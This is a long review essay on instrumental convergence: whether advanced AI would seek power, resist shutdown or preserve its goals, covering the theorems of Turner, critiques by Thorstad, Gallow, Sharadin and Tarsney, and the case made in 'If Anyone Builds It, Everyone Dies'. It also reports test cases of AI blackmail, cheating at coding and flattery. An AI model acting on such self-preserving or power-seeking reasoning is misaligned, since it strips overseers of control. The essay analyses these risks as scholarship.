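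The result also depends on what the settings control. Turner and Tadepalli use the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible moves. Suppose the explorer will die unless the first move is down the ladder. If the settings determine which final outcome the explorer aims for, most of them favour climbing down, because death rules out every other ending. If they determine only the first move, most of them favour one of the other four moves, and the explorer dies. An AI whose training gives it habits of action, without concern for distant outcomes, would be more like the second case. Turner and Tadepalli consider that case less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

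Turner and Tadepalli then argue that better training methods are more retargetable. The early learning algorithm DQN explored so poorly that it never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever rewards were assigned to the treasures. A better algorithm can fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, so swapping their values changes where it goes. From this they infer that AI systems of the time were harmless because those systems could not carry out complicated plans such as resisting shutdown, and that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

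The first part of this is convincing, since a useful training method must be able to produce systems that do many different things. The prediction about power-seeking again requires that the settings developers choose resemble a fair sample of all possible settings. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking AI, and would give no cause for concern if the AI were aligned. For example, a robot mapmaker that protected itself from being accidentally switched off would be doing what its owners wanted.

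### Turner's warning about reward

In the 2021 theorems, the reward function defines the agent's goal, but a trained network may have a different one. If engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, its goal may become a tidy room or the rewards themselves, or it may just acquire a habit of picking things up. Only a robot whose goal was to get rewards would necessarily have a reason to take control of the scoring system.

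Turner came to see confusing reward with goals as a serious mistake in his own work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that its unrealistic picture of reward could harm researchers' intuitions, and directed them to another of his essays, where he argues that reward is not what trained agents aim at. He also said that his later paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. In a footnote to that paper, they explain that reward changes how a network generalises but does not guarantee that it will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations.

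In a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader pointed out that the writer Gwern had disputed this view of reward, arguing against Turner that many reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. The theorems assume that training produces such agents. Even if Gwern is right about those algorithms, someone has to show that the assumption holds for each kind of training.

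Turner's warning does not affect the mathematics or rule out power-seeking by trained systems. An AI that wanted a tidy room and planned far enough ahead could still have a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an AI different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, their theorem could apply to the choice of rewards even if the AI did not want reward itself. But the reward would have to affect the AI's goals strongly. If an AI learned from human writing or earlier training to accept shutdown, and kept that disposition under nearly any later reward, the theorem would not apply.

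## From 2023: philosophers test how much instrumental convergence shows

Even if the theorems did apply to trained AI systems, they would leave open how far those systems would go to get power. From 2023, several philosophers examined that question. Thorstad, writing in June 2026, separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence. Applied to power, they are:

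1. Having power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for many goals and in many situations.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

When Bostrom defined instrumental convergence in 2012, he stated the first claim and treated the second as a consequence of it. Later definitions, including the one Bales and colleagues use, often contain only the first claim, but the argument that AI would be catastrophic requires the third.

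Thorstad illustrates the gaps between them with a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does want money, and hopes to receive a salary every month. But few people pursue great wealth or power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find world domination unappealing.

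The same gap can exist for an AI with one main project. Suppose an AI wants to prove a theorem and has a 50% chance of succeeding with the computers it already has. Renting more would raise its chance to 90%, and seizing every computer on Earth would raise it to 95%. The AI has a strong reason to rent, but seizing the rest would add only five percentage points. It would do that only if leaving people in charge mattered less than a twentieth as much to it as proving the theorem.

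The second claim can also fail because something useful may not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow (2024) points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, they may mean either that it would benefit from having power or that it would be rational for it to seek power. It is easier to show that an AI would benefit from power, but predicting that it will seek power requires showing that doing so would be rational.

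Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the AI's desires. He is right about downsides such as time away from a favourite project. But the probability of failure doesn't depend on what the AI wants, and it falls as an AI becomes more capable than the people who might stop it.

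### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad directs his criticism at the argument in Carlsmith's report. Its six premises are about what will happen by 2070. Shortened, and with Thorstad's labels, they are:

- **Possibility:** It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful agents.
- **Incentives:** People will have strong incentives to build them.
- **Alignment difficulty:** It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
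- **Power-seeking:** Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- **Disempowerment:** The problem will grow until it has disempowered all of humanity.
- **Catastrophe:** This will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's version, he estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities. He arrived at about 5%, with a range from about 1% to about 40% using lower and higher estimates for the premises. Bales and colleagues report a later estimate of more than 10%.

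Thorstad's three claims do not affect the premises about possibility and incentives. But people usually defend the power-seeking premise by saying that power is useful for many goals, and the alignment difficulty premise by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power isn't valuable. Both defences start from the first of the three claims, while the premises about disempowerment and catastrophe depend on the third. Halving both the probability of alignment difficulty and that of power-seeking would reduce Carlsmith's 5% estimate to 1.25%. Thorstad does not give an estimate of his own.

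The argument also needs to specify how bad the misalignment must be. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the third premise as saying that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. This is easier to believe than Carlsmith's version, but it covers even an AI that likes green tea slightly too much. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

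Thorstad sees little reason to expect either. In Russell's example, a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely.

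This is a good answer to the version of the paperclip story in which the machine takes an order too literally. It is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power, because a system waiting for its chance would give the same reply. Thorstad also argues that training on a wide range of material leaves fewer ways for goals to go wrong. In one experiment, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, though being able to explain a mistake does not guarantee avoiding it. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known failure of this kind is nearly as severe as the misalignment the argument requires.

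### Counting sheep

Thorstad then objects that the power-seeking theorems support the wrong premise. If an AI were already trying to take over the world, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not turn it off, but not why it wanted to take over.

Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources would fill this gap, but Thorstad doubts that their theorems support it. An AI might seize resources to keep its options open, but Gallow has argued that disempowering people could also remove options, by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. The theorems are about POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense, but this doesn't help either, because an AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek POWER.

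Another of Thorstad's objections is that, if the theorems did identify a danger, it would be suspiciously easy to remove. He imagines "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. A simpler version fits the entrance hall from the discussion of the theorems, where staying on was best in four of the six orders of reward. Now replace shutdown with ten harmless permanent states, in which the agent counts sheep in ten slightly different ways:

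| | Harmless endings | Other endings | Share of orders in which a harmless ending is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one shutdown state | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| With ten sheep-counting states | 10 | 2 | 5/6 |

Ten of the twelve final states are now on the harmless side, so choosing that side is best under most orderings of the states by reward. If the counting argument were sound, engineers could make AIs safe by giving them enough ways to count sheep. The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that these ten states are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will prefer.

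A defender could say that the laboratory and the library differ in ways an AI might care about, while the ten ways of counting sheep do not. The world outside Dreamland also offers a vast number of futures that differ in ways an AI might care about. This seems right, but the argument then depends on which differences a trained AI will care about instead of on the number of futures, and the theorems do not establish which differences those are.

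Thorstad's remaining objection builds on his point that agents act on the values they have. He considers helping an old lady across the street slightly good and robbing her terrible. If someone swapped those values, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he is just lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options would increase the number of ways to shuffle his values that favour a crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligence could just as reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

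The example of the old lady shows that counting bad options is a poor way to predict behaviour. It is less reassuring about AI, because we have long experience of how people come to have decent values and much less experience of how AI systems do. The argument from capability and unknown goals raises the question of whether training is as dependable as a decent upbringing, which we can't answer from the theorems or the example.

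### An AI with random desires

Gallow grants much of what Thorstad disputes. He supposes that a superintelligent AI will have desires and that, without careful planning, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. To work out what such an AI would probably do, he assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies the AI. He assumes that we expect the same number for every world, that each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and that we learn nothing about one number from another.

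In any single decision between two actions, such as calculating the digits of pi and getting rid of humanity, this AI is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow lets the AI care about what it does as well as what it achieves, so it might prefer to keep calculating.

With three or more actions, the AI leans towards those that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average of many random numbers, which will rarely be very high or very low. If the result is certain, the expected value is a single random number, which is more likely to be extreme. The AI picks the highest expected value, so predictable actions win more often (they also come last more often). When the random numbers for all worlds follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to

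√(Σ P(w | a)²)

where *w* runs over the possible worlds. This equals 1 for an action with a certain result and 0.5 for one with an even chance of four different results. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the AI has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable one and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve desires. Suppose the AI must choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and today it can change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can have whichever of the two it likes better. It therefore compares one random number, for changing its desires and getting *a*, with the higher of two others, for keeping its desires and getting *a* or *b*. If all three have the same distribution, the AI prefers to keep its desires two times out of three.

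A similar comparison produces a preference for keeping choices open. Suppose an AI is offered ten prizes, one each day, and must take exactly one. It will take the first prize, giving up the other nine, only if it likes the first best. If its desires are random, there is therefore a 90% chance that it will wait.

These tendencies only partly overlap with the five goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow confirms a tendency to preserve goals, but he finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or acquiring resources. If anything, an AI that improves its own mind leaves more to chance, because it can't know in advance what it will decide afterwards.

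Keeping choices open can also mean risking death. Gallow imagines a game in which an AI can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. An AI with random desires will probably play, since far more of its possible plans begin with playing than with stopping.

Even the tendencies that Gallow finds may not threaten people. An AI that wants to preserve its desires may resist anyone who tries to shut it down and change them, but people may also be useful to it. And an action can be more likely than its alternatives but still unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

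Gallow's verdict depends heavily on how he models random desires. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably also like a world with a million and one, but in his model the values it gives the two worlds are independent. If agents value similar worlds similarly, things that help bring about many similar outcomes, such as energy or better technology, could appeal to many more agents. Bales and colleagues object more broadly that future AI systems will not have random desires at all. This objection weakens Gallow's case against Bostrom's list and the theorems supporting the list equally.

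Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could let people change its goals without making a mistake in reasoning. It could still be true, as Gallow found, that most random desires favour keeping those desires.

### More resources than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's argument depends on the answer, because an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. We therefore need to know what counts as promoting a goal before we can know what nearly all agents have reason to do.

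The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, but more likely than what? Suppose that Artie has applied for a job and will get it if he does nothing, but will lose it if he contacts anyone. If promoting a goal means making success more likely than it would be if he did nothing, then doing nothing cannot promote his goal, though it is the only way for him to get the job. Sharadin's solution is always to compare two actions:

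Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if P(G | X) > P(G | Y).

On this account, nearly every agent has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this matters only to an agent that has to choose between the two. Sharadin thinks the claim about resources has the same fault. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none plausibly promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an AI has no third option. Sharadin suggests, only half seriously, that a basic income for AIs would give them one.

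Instrumental convergence would be dangerous if extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources promoted almost any goal, but Sharadin says they don't. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. This doesn't help Bostrom, because an agent that wants to count grains of sand hasn't counted any more of them by acquiring a power station.

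Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources would be better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that seeking extreme amounts of resources is harder and riskier than seeking moderate amounts, so it may not be the better plan even for an agent that could use them all.

The stick of gum example refutes the claim that almost every goal gives an agent reason to acquire vast resources. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that AIs with open-ended goals would have such a reason, and companies may well want AIs to pursue open-ended goals like raising profits. Sharadin's point that extreme resources are difficult to acquire is convincing for people and today's organisations, but how strongly it applies to an AI depends on how much opposition the AI would face and how easily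 it could overcome it.

### When the AI could have nearly everything

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of what Gallow and Thorstad reject. Like them, he thinks the existing theorems assume too much about agents' goals and surroundings. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance, but the agent must prefer some outcomes to others.

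Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. If position A allows everything that position B allows and more, a random agent choosing between them is more likely to choose A. If A extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually counts as power, because a living agent can normally do nothing and so produce the same results as if it were dead.

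Tarsney and Gallow reach seemingly conflicting conclusions because they model different agents. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, while Gallow's can also care about how it reaches them, so it may value being alive and idle less than being dead. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to consider such an aversion more likely than an attraction to power. Developers, however, know something about the agents they have trained, and can try to make the aversion more likely.

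Most real choices also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. A case with four possible outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

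An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It should rule out the fourth, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It should raise the probability of its favourite, which gives it an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

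The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any expected-value maximiser, whether easy or hard to please, absolute power has at least as much expected value as any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it.

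The chance of success determines whether we can predict an agent's choice without knowing its goals. Suppose both agents are in the second position, where they can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2. They can also gamble on absolute power, with a value of 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. Without gambling, the agent that is easy to please expects 5/6, so it will gamble only if its chance of success is above 83%. The one that is hard to please expects 1/2, so it needs only a chance above 50%. Both will gamble at 95%, and neither will at 30%. At 65%, only the agent that is hard to please will gamble, so the prediction depends on which kind of agent it is.

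As in the off-switch calculation, an AI's chance of taking power from humans depends mainly on the capability gap. Tarsney's result adds that if the gap is small, general reasoning about power may not even show which option an AI should prefer. He expects such reasoning to reveal relatively little about AIs in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for near-absolute control. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore depends on a large capability gap even to establish what the AI would want.

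An AI could also have great power without taking it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept any topping another person suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so his result is bad news for people only if the AI's goals conflict with theirs. He does not argue that they will, and he is unsure whether alignment will be difficult.

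### Conflict without destruction

In two papers in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, philosophers debate how much these results weaken the case for catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI or avoid developing it. One is successful alignment, and they gave instrumental convergence as a reason to doubt that it will happen. They argued that an AI that seized control of the Earth would be better able to achieve whatever goals it had.

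Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that the thesis leaves open how much power an AI would seek and what it would give up to get it. A father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but that does not mean he should always want more. Nation-states have conflicting goals and pursue power, yet they do not inevitably destroy each other. Svarc says that Cappelen and colleagues would have to defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best way to achieve everything it wants, even if doing so destroys humanity. He calls this claim Instrumental Power Risk.

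Cappelen and colleagues say they sympathize with the general point, and they cite Gallow's results as a reason for caution. But they think the comparison with nation-states is misleading. States keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only when each side can seriously hurt the other, and humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering thousands of years, and they think even nation-states might cause something close to extinction in that time.

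The point about deterrence is a strong reply to the example of nation-states, but not to the example of the father. Fear of retaliation from the neighbours is not the only reason a father doesn't try to take over the world. Deterrence matters when an agent would otherwise want to do harm, and Svarc is asking whether an AI would want to.

Cappelen and colleagues do offer a possible reason. Humans might keep destroying AIs and replacing them with better models, take what they produce, and frustrate most of their goals. Under those conditions, a desire for survival or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe. They divide the estimate into three probabilities: that an AI will seek power and self-preservation, that humans will treat it very badly, and that catastrophe will follow if both are true. Multiplying invented values of 50%, 40% and 20% gives 4%.

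They say that this only has to lower the probability of successful alignment by "a few percentage points", because instrumental convergence is just one of their reasons for doubting that alignment will succeed. Bostrom gave the thesis a much larger role in *Superintelligence*. Their argument also depends partly on how people choose to treat AI systems, which nobody can infer from the usefulness of power.

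## 2025: the case in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and its critics

Cappelen and colleagues gave instrumental convergence only a small part in their case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it more heavily, but they first argue, at greater length, that developers cannot control what goals an AI ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. MIRI, where both work, makes nearly the same case in *The Problem*, an essay it wrote independently of the book and first posted in February 2025.

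The shared argument has five steps:

1. Engineers grow an AI by training it, and do not design its motives.
2. Many different motives would produce the behaviour that training rewards, so training does not settle which of them the AI acquires.
3. A much more capable AI will act on its motives in new ways, and what satisfies them best will not be a world of living, flourishing humans.
4. Such an AI will take resources that people need and stop people from interfering.
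5. Developers therefore have to get the motives right before any AI is able to win, because they will have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

### The barn painter

Engineers train neural networks with a procedure called gradient descent. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says that people designed this procedure but not the networks it produces. He says this is a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

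On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs might not want what their developers trained them to want. They imagine someone training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and most likely a mixture of many such things. All of these lead to a red barn, but they would lead to different behaviour if the AI could paint the whole valley or get approving looks without painting anything.

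Yudkowsky and Soares describe the good behaviour of today's AIs as a balance between many internal forces. The balance depends on how intelligent the AI is and what situations it meets, so it can shift even without further training. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, such an AI might want thousands or millions of different things. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree with Cegłowski that complex minds have complex motives, so his complaint is not an objection to their book. They think this complexity makes an AI's motives harder to predict.

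### Why indifference would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares use instrumental convergence to explain why an AI with strange preferences would harm people it has nothing against instead of ignoring them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends.

Like Bostrom, MIRI argues that an AI would have other uses for the resources people need. It adds that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, which gives the first a reason to stop them. Even an AI too powerful for people to threaten might expand its machinery so fast that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some optimists cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone worse. MIRI answers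 that trade stops when one side gains more by overpowering the other, and that people stopped trading with horses after they invented the car.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares connect the AI's hunger for resources to its open-ended preferences, the ones it can always satisfy further with more resources. An AI with many preferences is likely to have at least one of these. If each preference had a 1% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, the chance that an AI with 100 preferences had at least one would be

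1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and with 1,000 preferences it would be nearly certain. This goes some way towards answering Sharadin, who said that nobody had shown that most goals are open-ended, because here only one of them has to be.

But the same calculation applies to preferences that favour us. If each preference had a 1% chance of being a wish to keep humans alive, an AI with 1,000 preferences would almost certainly have that wish too. Its behaviour would then depend on how strong each preference was, which the calculation leaves out.

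Transformer's *Book Review* similarly finds no compelling explanation in the book for why humans keep monkeys around, although eliminating them might suit our purposes better. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the hope behind such examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They argue that an AI's preferences could be slightly human-like in many ways, most of which would not give humanity even a slightly nice future. They also argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

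That is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to share our idea of a good future, but the monkeys need much less. They survive because some people mildly prefer a world with monkeys in it and because sparing them requires little sacrifice. An AI that drew most of its energy directly from the Sun might also give up little by sparing the Earth. Defenders of the book reply that an indifferent AI would use both the Sun and the Earth if the Earth's resources were worth more than the effort of collecting them. This is true of a completely indifferent AI, but a weak preference for our survival could outweigh a small gain.

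### Sweet food and sperm banks

The case for expecting strange motives relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, through an organism's own children or those of its relatives. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. MIRI treats it as the counterpart of the score engineers use in training, because it is a single, simple standard.

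The humans who emerged from this process want many other things. In MIRI's example, sweet and fatty flavours were once reliable signs of nourishing food, so ancestors who liked those flavours ate well and had more children. Their descendants invented junk food, which supplies the flavours without much of the nourishment. Anyone watching early humans eat could easily have concluded that they wanted nutrition. The mistake would have become obvious only when people could make foods their ancestors had never encountered.

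Reproduction followed the same pattern. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, men would compete for appointments at sperm banks, but hardly any do. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for $1, to give a million of next year's babies one of your chromosomes each. A child normally inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, so accepting would pass on as many chromosomes as having about 43,000 children. (Yudkowsky and Soares divide by 46 and get half that.) About 49% of more than 1,500 people refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the results too seriously, since the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers and some may just have distrusted the superbeing.

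Yudkowsky and Soares apply a general lesson from the human sweet tooth to AI. They argue that selecting hard for one result can produce a mind that wants other things, which happened to accompany that result at the time. This mismatch may stay hidden until the mind has new options.

Human evolution proves that a selection process can produce motives that differ from what it selected for. But it is only one case, so it does not show how often this happens under a different procedure or how far the motives usually stray. Natural selection also has no foresight and could not respond when people invented contraception, whereas developers who see an AI pursuing the wrong goals can retrain it, as long as the AI does not prevent them.

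### Genes and networks

The best-known criticism of the analogy is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize. They point out that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. That network's quirks would be hard to predict from the original objective, but they argue that this is little evidence about a network that engineers train directly.

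They conclude that "you do get what you train for," because they think gradient descent has more in common with learning in a human brain, and that upbringing predicts values well. Someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted the difference, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, and argued that it makes matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people really care about honesty and friendship were a simple way of making them look trustworthy. Gradient descent can produce more complicated solutions. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand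 times as much as the genome. A network that large can store a vast range of conversational patterns, so it may be able to look friendly without being friendly.

This reply answers part of the objection. Developers can shape behaviour very finely by adjusting every number, but that is not the same as controlling motives. However, the reply also weakens the original analogy. If the genome's small size explains why evolution produced real friendship, it may equally explain why evolution produced a crude liking for sweetness, since genes could not store a full knowledge of nutrition. A training procedure with a thousand times as much room for information may not need such crude substitutes. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why the genome's small size accounts for human kindness but not for the human taste for junk food.

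The lending example has a weakness too. The child in it has a human brain, which is already disposed to absorb moral attitudes from the people around it. Barnett and colleagues do not show that a neural network has a similar disposition.

A third comparison, selective breeding, may be better than either of these. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding, in which people choose the parents with a result in mind, than like natural selection. A defender of the book objected in an online discussion that breeders start with a dog, whose basic traits they know and can stretch only so far, while AI developers have no such starting point. A critic answered that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, which no dog breeder can do.

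The defender's reply identifies an important difference, but developers do have human writing as a starting point. Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this plausibly gives a model human-like concepts of honesty and harmlessness early on. Having these concepts does not make the model care about being honest or harmless, but it may make it easier to train the model to care.

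### Ignorance or chaos

Another objection is that the book confuses training being chaotic with developers not knowing which training data would produce the desired behaviour. If training were chaotic, a tiny change in the data could produce a completely different AI, and no choice of data would be dependable, whereas developers who merely don't know which data to use may be able to find out.

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Infinitely many curves pass through all three, including

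y = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number *k*. At x = 4 this formula gives 4 + 6*k*, which could be anything, so the data alone do not determine the answer. But neural networks favour simple patterns, and a network that had learned these points would be much more likely to answer 4 than 4,000. The critic argued that the book therefore has to explain why the simplest pattern that fits friendly behaviour would be an unfriendly one.

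A defender replied that leaving out this preference for simplicity was neither untrue nor misleading, because developers would still choose the data and still not get the AI they want. That only repeats the claim, since the critic had asked why choosing the data would not give developers the AI they want. A better reply would be that people's ratings contain mistakes, and that "say whatever the raters like" may be a simpler pattern than "be honest". This would give a reason, but it would also lead back to Hubinger's disagreement with Belrose and Pope about which minds training easily produces.

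### Alien drives or human ones

On the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating at coding, flattery and encouraging users' delusions. They say this is what one would expect from AIs with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that every behaviour on the list is distinctly human, including a chatbot's praise of Hitler, who was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare and better fits a theory of "human drives".

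Other behaviour on the page is harder to call human. Chatbots left talking to each other drift into gibberish, and one model kept walling players of the video game *Minecraft* into a small box to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to "jailbreaks", strange inputs that make a model ignore its rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that a superintelligence will not constantly receive inputs designed to confuse it. That is probably true, but Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned about unfamiliar situations in general, and an AI that gains control over its surroundings can create those for itself.

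The website's more basic reply is that behaviour is weak evidence of what produces it. A language model can play a sea captain without becoming one, and it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. This fairly answers anyone who infers human motives from human-sounding behaviour. But it also weakens the list of six, because a model that can imitate friendliness without being friendly can also imitate a blackmailer without having alien drives, or any lasting drives at all.

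Human drives alone would not be reassuring, since many humans have killed for power. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept morally similar AIs. That is reasonable, but people would presumably be careful about which humans they made superintelligent.

Carlsmith questions whether alien motives would matter so much. He agrees that they would be dangerous in an AI that pursued its own long-term ambitions as hard as it could, but he doesn't think developers need to build one. He thinks they need an AI that follows instructions safely, and that its motives could be imperfect in many ways without causing disaster.

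MIRI's answer to proposals like this, given in its essay, is that solving hard problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because the world keeps producing obstacles and the AI has to keep finding ways round them. An AI trying to move a ball up a hill would treat people who got in its way as obstacles too. This is a good reason to expect useful AIs to be persistent, but it does not explain why the persistence would override everything else, because an AI could be just as persistent in looking for plans that its operators would approve.

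### What would count as evidence

Barnett and colleagues charge in their title that no observation could refute the theory. They complain that the chapter with the main argument contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about a fictional AI company, but almost no experimental results. In *More Was Possible*, Collier likewise finds that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would get such capable AIs to behave in a friendly way, yet always maintain that new evidence fits their views.

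Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies have repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. They are just as cautious in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* about how some of Anthropic's Claude models resist attempts to make them harmful, because an AI that cared only about some brittle substitute for harmlessness would also resist.

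Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would make us suspect everyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison us all, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the coworker on the basis that we know a lot about people, and poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has that kind of experience with AIs that could overpower us.

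The complaint has more force against the way Yudkowsky and Soares use bad behaviour. If their theory predicts bizarre failures, the absence of such failures would have been strong evidence against it. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that AIs have alien drives and that it is easy to make them nice. Suppose bizarre failures are 90% likely in the first case and 30% likely in the second. Seeing such failures would then raise the probability of alien drives from 50% to 75%, while seeing none would have lowered it to 12.5%.

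The theory is falsifiable in some respects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the way to learn about an AI's drives is to watch it in strange, high-pressure situations. If future AIs behaved well even in such situations, and nobody could jailbreak them, that should count heavily against the theory.

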